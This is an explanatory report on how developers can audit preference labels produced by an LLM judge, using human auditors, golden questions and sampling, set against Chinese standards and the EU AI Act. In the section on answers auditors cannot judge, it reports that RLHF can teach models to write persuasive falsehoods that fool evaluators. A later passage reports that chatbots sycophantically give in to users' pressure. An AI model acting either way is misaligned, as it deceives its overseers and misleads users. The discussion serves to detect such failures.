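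Replacing unreliable auditors is expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, discarded the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers for inattention and poor annotations. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples and were more accurate (80.8% against 68.5%), though the student sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Supervised auditors may therefore be cheaper than crowdworkers once discarded work is counted, and it is easier to make sure they do the work themselves.

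The developer should also set the rules for excluding auditors before comparing any of them with the judge. Otherwise, the developer could remove the auditors who disagree with it most and report the high agreement of those who remain.

### Checking the auditors' effort

Hidden check questions, often called golden questions, are pairs with known answers mixed in with the ordinary ones. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that check questions need clear answers and the same format as the ordinary pairs. An item that tells people to select the first option has a clear answer but is easy to recognise as a check. In a test with 90 crowdworkers, people who answered every check question correctly were more accurate on the other pairs than people who missed any. The gap was larger when the check questions were realistic pairs.

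The paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred check questions, partly because annotators can exploit a small set. A small set is also less likely to reveal occasional carelessness. An auditor who guesses on 10% of pairs will get about 5% of the check questions wrong, which leaves a 36% chance of answering all 20 correctly in a set of 20, and an 8% chance of answering all 50 correctly in a set of 50.

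Liu, Cai and colleagues choose the questions by finding pairs on which a reward model is very confident, and suggest that experts filter them. An audit of machine labels needs this expert step, because a reward model trained on a biased judge's labels may be most confident about pairs with one very long answer. Without it, the developer would penalise the auditors who resisted the bias.

Developers can also compare an annotator's labels with an expert's, or show the annotator some pairs twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare these two methods. They assume that an annotator pays full attention to a share η of pairs and guesses on the rest. If *a* is the rate at which an attentive annotator would match the check, the expected rate is

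$$\eta a + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

Suppose the developer wants to distinguish a good annotator, who attends to 95% of pairs, from a poor one, who attends to 80%. The table allows a 5% risk of failing the good annotator and a 10% risk of passing the poor one, and uses the normal approximation from the section on sample size.

| What the developer compares the label with | Match when attentive | Good annotator | Poor annotator | Checks needed |
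|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's label | 80% | 78.5% | 74.0% | about 760 |
| The annotator's own earlier label | 99% | 96.6% | 89.2% | about 90 |
| The annotator's own earlier label | 90% | 88.0% | 82.0% | about 290 |

Expert checks need so many pairs because attentive people also disagree with experts, which hides much of the effect of guessing. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that even an ideal checker, who knew how the whole population would divide on each pair, would need roughly 100 to 500 samples per annotator on three of four preference datasets. A company that can afford to have experts check a few hundred of each annotator's 1,000 weekly labels could reasonably hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

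Repeated labels are more efficient if attentive people rarely contradict themselves. But the method assumes that careless people guess at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer, or always asks the same chatbot, will be very consistent and so look attentive. Golden questions on which the shorter answer is clearly better can catch people who always pick the longer one, so the two methods work best together.

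A 300-pair audit is too small to assess each auditor this way. If ten people label 30 pairs each, the developer can't collect 90 repeats from any of them without multiplying the work. It can pool the repeats to estimate how attentive the team is as a whole, and it should choose auditors it already has reason to trust.

### What a bonus can guarantee

Liu, Wang and colleagues also ask how a company should use these checks to set pay. They compare a fixed bonus for passing an overall test with pay that rises in proportion to the average result. For each, they measure how much worse off the company is than if it could observe effort directly.

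With *n* checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under proportional pay, but only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under the fixed bonus. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would cut it to about 25% of its original size under proportional pay and about 44% under the bonus. The fixed bonus does worse because more checks make the result more predictable, so annotators can safely work closer to the minimum.

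The proof guarantees only how fast the shortfall shrinks. It doesn't give a number of checks that is always enough, because that depends on how much annotators value the money and dislike the effort. It also assumes that they respond rationally to pay. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, by finishing in the most accurate 10%, but the bonus had no consistent effect. The prize may have been too small or too hard to win, but Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying and found the task difficult; more pay can't make up for missing knowledge, such as when an annotator has never heard of a particular drug interaction.

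Any bonus should depend on auditors' accuracy on golden questions or their consistency on repeated pairs, never on their agreement with the machine judge. Paying for agreement would reward auditors for guessing what the machine chose, even in a blind audit.

### Answers that auditors cannot judge

Even honest, attentive auditors miss some errors. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that ChatGPT training data rated "flawless" contained flaws. Checking long code or a medical argument can take much longer than reading it, so an auditor with two minutes will often have to judge it by how convincing it seems.

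Training can make this problem worse. *Aligning to Illusions* cites evidence from Wen and colleagues (2024) that RLHF can teach language models to mislead people. The incentive arises because an evaluator who can't tell a right answer from one that merely looks right will give both the same reward.

An audit can then show improvement while the labels get worse. Suppose 10% of the health pairs contain a persuasive falsehood that fools both the judge and the auditors, and they agree on 80% of the other pairs. Measured agreement is

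$$0.10\times 100\% + 0.90\times 80\% = 82\%$$

Doctors with enough time would reject all the labels in the first group. If they judged the rest as the auditors did, their agreement rate would be 72%. If the policy learns to write persuasive falsehoods and their share rises to 30%, the auditors' agreement rate rises to 86% while the doctors' falls to 56%. Having the same auditors check more labels would not reveal this drop.

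Auditors should therefore be able to mark a pair as too hard for them to judge, and the developer should send those pairs to someone better qualified. If the developer drops them instead, the agreement rate covers only the pairs that were easy to judge.

### Experts and AI assistance

Expert auditors are the obvious choice, but they are slow and expensive. At fifteen minutes a pair, 300 pairs take 75 hours, so a developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between many quick labels and a few careful ones. One hundred careful labels give a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is still better than a precise estimate based on labels from people who can't tell which response is right.

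AI assistance could stretch this budget. The best human labels for Skywork-Reward-V2 came from annotators who had AI assistance, guidelines and search engines, so it isn't clear how much the AI contributed. An assistant that finds the source for a claim or runs the code gives an auditor something to verify, which is better than guessing.

The objection to giving auditors an AI assistant is that the audit then depends on machines again, and the assistant may share the judge's biases. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a method for checking labels from people and models, gives the example of a wrong label that favours the longer response and can pass two model checks in a row. An auditor who relies on the opinion of a model with the same bias adds little to the audit.

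Chatbots also tend to give in to their users. *Aligning to Illusions* tested whether models would abandon a preference they had just explained when the experimenter pressed them to. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. These are not the newest models, but a chatbot will still probably agree with an auditor who says which answer looks better before asking for help.

These problems justify limiting assistance but not banning it. The auditor can commit to an answer before using the assistant, as in a blind audit, and ask it for evidence without asking which response is better. The assistant should come from a different model family than the judge, though the two may still share biases.

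The developer can then measure the effect of the assistance by giving unassisted experts plenty of time to label a random part of the audit. Suppose assisted auditors agree with the judge on 85% of 1,000 pairs. On a random 100 of these pairs, the assisted auditors agree with the judge 84% of the time and the experts 78%. Subtracting the six-point difference from 85% gives a corrected rate of 79%, with a margin of error of at least five points. This is the same method that uses human labels to correct a machine judge.

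## Existing rules, and what a certificate would have to state

A developer who runs a careful audit still has to decide what to tell buyers and regulators about it. Chinese standards call for people to check annotations, including those made by machines, and the EU AI Act regulates labelling for some systems. Neither sets a sample size for auditing preference labels.

### Functional and safety annotation in China

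The main Chinese standard is *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued with the national standards body as GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard defines annotation as manual or automatic, so machine labels count as annotation.

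The required checks depend on the purpose of the annotation:

- Functional annotation teaches a model to perform tasks. People must sample every batch. If they find inaccurate content, the company has to redo the batch, and if they find illegal or "unhealthy" content, it has to discard the batch.
- Safety annotation makes a model's answers safer. At least one reviewer must approve every item.

In both cases, nobody may review a task they annotated. When an LLM judge supplies the labels, any human reviewer meets this condition, even the engineer who wrote the judge's prompt and wants the judge to pass.

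The sampling rule has no minimum sample size. Under a literal reading, a single inaccurate item in the sample fails the whole batch, which is acceptance sampling with a cut-off of zero. That gives companies a reason to check as few items as possible. If people disagree with 20% of the labels, a sample of five pairs has a 33% chance of containing no disagreements, while a sample of 20 has a 1% chance. Regulators probably don't mean to count every disagreement over a close pair as an inaccuracy, but the standard does not define accuracy for preferences.

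The rule for safety annotation amounts to a 100% audit rate. Under this standard, people would have had to approve all 182,831 harmlessness labels in Constitutional AI, taking about 3,000 hours at a minute per pair. Such approval is also a review rather than a blind audit. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation of the earlier technical document TC260-003, requires giving annotators "adequate and reasonable time" for each task. The 2025 standard has no such clause, so it does not expressly rule out two-second approvals.

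"Safety" also has a broader meaning here than in most research on preference data. The standard lists 31 risks, many of them familiar, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. But the first group concerns "socialist core values" and includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. A reviewer who approves a safety label may therefore be confirming that an answer is politically acceptable. Checking every label does not settle whose preferences the auditors express, and this is an extreme case of that problem.

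The letters GB/T mean that the standard is recommended, not mandatory. Companies still have reason to follow it, because SAMR designed it to support the filing process for services that can shape public opinion. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Preference data in the annotation standard

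A companion standard, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674-2025), took effect on the same day and covers preference data directly. It defines preference annotation as annotators scoring or ranking responses to the same prompt, and it defines annotators as people. But its general definition of annotation includes automated methods. Labelling a dataset entirely with an LLM judge therefore clearly counts as annotation, but it is less clear that it counts as preference annotation.

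Companies can have people who did not work on the batch review a random sample, or they can have software check the labels first and people sample the results. The second option would let one language model label the pairs and another check them, with people reviewing only some of the second model's findings. The standard doesn't specify whether people must sample the labels that the software passed as well as those it flagged. If they review only flagged labels, they will never audit the mistakes that both models share.

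For safety pairs, the preferred response must contain none of the listed risks and must handle the prompt sensibly. A reviewer can confirm this without comparing the two responses. If both responses meet these requirements, the pair passes whichever one the judge chose, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that people share the judge's preferences.

The standard's examples are much easier to judge than most real pairs. In one, a user wants to download pirated software, and the preferred answer refuses while the other gives download addresses. In another, the user asks about Beijing, and the worse answer recommends a trip to Nanjing.

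If more than 5% of the safety items fail the review, the company has to discard the batch. Reviewers see every item, so sampling error is not a problem, but careless approval is. Suppose 8% of the items are bad and reviewers approve 40% of all items without reading them. They will reject only

$$0.60\times 8\% = 4.8\%$$

of the items, and the batch will pass.

The 5% limit already appeared in the 2024 draft, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) translates. But the minimum share of annotations that should concern safety fell from 30% in the draft to 3% in the final text, which also recommends at least 200 items for each main risk. In a dataset of 500,000 pairs, this cuts the minimum number of items that need individual approval from 150,000 to 15,000.

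Neither version gives a sample size for the other annotations. The draft has testers select "a certain amount" of data at random, and the final version has assessors mainly inspect the company's records. However, the final version makes the manual check more independent by giving it to randomly chosen people from outside the batch.

### What a sample of 4,000 can show

TC260-003 required companies to have people check at least 4,000 items drawn at random from all their training data. At least 96% of those items had to contain none of the 31 risks. Software also had to check at least 10% of the data, with a pass rate of 98%. The 2025 standard keeps these numbers but moves them to an appendix of reference methods and applies them separately to each type of data, such as text or images.

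A sample of 4,000 passes if it contains no more than 160 bad items. The table gives the approximate chance of passing for different shares of bad items in the data.

| Bad items in the training data | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4.0% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5.0% | 0.2% |

This is a precise test, and a company that passes can be fairly confident that less than about 4.6% of its data is bad. But if 4% of a billion documents are bad, that is still 40 million. The software check is less reliable than its size suggests. A classifier that finds only half the bad items and raises no false alarms will report that 98% of the data is clean when only 96% is.

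Neither check tests preference labels. If a judge always chose the worse of two harmless answers, every label would be wrong and every pair would still qualify. The sample would also contain very few preference pairs, because training data includes the text used in the first stage of training. If the data held a billion documents and 500,000 preference pairs, 4,000 random draws would include about two pairs. With the same effort, people could blindly label 4,000 random preference pairs and measure an agreement rate of 80% to within 1.2 points, so a company that can afford the existing check could probably pay for a good label audit instead.

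The 2025 standard comes closest to requiring a certificate in its rules for bought data. A company may use commercial training data only if the seller provides commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, with supporting evidence, and the company must review both the commitments and the evidence. The standard does not specify what the evidence should contain, so a seller of preference labels could meet the wording with anything from a full audit report to a sentence promising that experts had checked the data.

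### Labelling and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the quality of training data (Article 10) separately from human oversight of finished systems (Article 14). Both articles apply to high-risk AI systems, which include those used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The European Commission's official text of *Article 10* requires providers to manage their training, validation and testing data in ways "appropriate for the intended purpose of the high-risk AI system". It names annotation and labelling, and also covers the assumptions providers make about what their data should measure. For preference labels, a provider could reasonably have to explain whether the labels represent its own researchers, expert judgment or the public. But the article's wording on annotation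 and labelling sets no audit rate or agreement threshold and does not require a person to make or check each label.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it when necessary. A recruiter who can reject a program's ranking of job applicants provides this kind of oversight, while someone who checked the program's training labels two years earlier does not. A company can therefore comply with Article 14 without auditing any preference labels, and even a perfect label audit would not by itself make the company compliant.

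Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems through an amendment called the AI Omnibus. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to an article in the National Law Review.

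General-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots, come under a separate chapter of the Act. Their providers must document the model, among other duties, but they do not have to check a fixed share of preference labels. Being general-purpose does not by itself bring a model under Articles 10 and 14.

Article 10 could still apply to preference labels when someone uses such a model in a high-risk system. If a company trains a general-purpose model to assess job applicants using its own preference pairs, those pairs are training data for the system, and the article should cover how the company labelled them. If the company buys a finished model and adds only a prompt, it is much less clear that the article covers labels the original developer collected years earlier. A certificate from the developer would then be useful, because the company cannot inspect the labels itself.

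### An illustrative certificate

The following certificate is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. The dataset contains 500,000 machine-labelled pairs of chatbot answers, and the developer plans to start training on 1 July.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 400,000 pairs on everyday questions, 60,000 on money and 40,000 on health |
| Judge | One named model version, which saw each pair in both orders; full prompt and settings attached |
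| Audit probabilities | 0.2% for everyday questions, 1% for money and 1.5% for health, with random draws within each topic |
| Auditors | Twelve people, including four nurses who labelled the health pairs; none worked on the judge |
| Blind or not | Blind: auditors saw neither the machine's choice nor its confidence |
| Human–human agreement | A second auditor labelled 200 random audited pairs in each topic, also blind |
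| Rejection rule | Signed on 1 June, before the audit: reject the dataset if overall agreement is below 78%, remove any topic below 75%, and allow no second sample of the same labels |
| Person with authority | Head of data quality, who does not report to the training team |
| Action taken | Removed all 40,000 health pairs on 22 June |
| Length bias | On the remaining topics, the judge chose the longer answer in 141 of 256 disagreements; 112 to 144 would be normal if length played no part |
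| Dangerous answers | Auditors found no label favouring one in the remaining topics; up to about 1,500 such labels could remain among the everyday pairs and 300 among the money pairs |
| Expiry | Covers only the labels in this file; new pairs need a new audit, as does any change to the existing labels |

The certificate would also include the results by topic:

| Pairs | Number | Audited | Judge and auditor agree | 95% interval | Two auditors agree |
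|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 400,000 | 800 | 83% | 80–85% | 82% |
| Money | 60,000 | 600 | 80% | 77–83% | 81% |
| Health | 40,000 | 600 | 74% | 70–77% | 85% |
| All pairs before removal | 500,000 | 2,000 | 81.9% | 79.8–84.1% | 82.1% |
| Certified pairs | 460,000 | 1,400 | 82.6% | 80.3–84.9% | 81.9% |

The overall rates weight each topic by its size. The raw agreement rate across audits is lower, at 79.4%, because the developer deliberately sampled health and money more heavily. The 2,000 audits cover 0.4% of the dataset.

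The health result shows why the certificate has to state human–human agreement. The judge agreed with the nurses on 74% of the pairs, while the nurses agreed with one another on 85%, so the judge was making mistakes that a second nurse usually would not. Without the 85% figure, the judge's lower rate might only mean that health questions are difficult. The interval for the judge's rate includes the 75% threshold, so the true rate may have been just above it. The developer removed the topic anyway because the rule, set in advance, used the measured rate.

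The developer would need to justify the 78% and 75% thresholds separately. It could base them on training experiments, or measure how often two people agree in a pilot sample and subtract a margin chosen in advance.

### Claims the certificate supports

Buyers will probably remember one sentence from a certificate, so the developer has to be careful about which sentence it advertises.

| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
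|---|---|---|
| "Our auditors would agree with 80–85% of these labels." | Yes | The auditors labelled a random sample without seeing the judge's choices. |
| "People supervised the labelling." | Yes, if the developer explains how | People measured the labels, and someone with the authority to reject them removed a topic before training. |
| "The judge is as good as a second auditor." | No | On everyday questions, the difference between the two agreement rates has a margin of about six points. |
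| "The dataset contains no dangerous labels." | No | The audit could have missed about 1,500 of them among the everyday pairs alone. |
| "People labelled this dataset." | No | No auditor saw 99.7% of the certified pairs. |
| "The labels reflect what the public wants." | No | Twelve auditors are not a representative sample of the public. |
| "A model trained on this data will be safe." | No | The audit tested the labels, not the model. |

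The certificate would not satisfy every existing rule either. A Chinese company would still need a person to approve each safety pair, though it could use the certificate as evidence of quality when it buys functional data. In the EU, a provider could use the certificate to document its labelling under Article 10, but a regulator might not consider it sufficient.

All of this assumes that the developer tells the truth. A buyer who receives the dataset can test this by drawing 100 random pairs, weighting the topics by size, and having its own auditors label them blind. This costs $100 to $1,000 at Lambert's prices. The margin of error is about seven points, so the check would expose an invented agreement rate, but not one inflated by two or three points. The buyer's auditors may also have different standards from the developer's, so a large gap is a reason to compare their instructions before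 alleging fraud.
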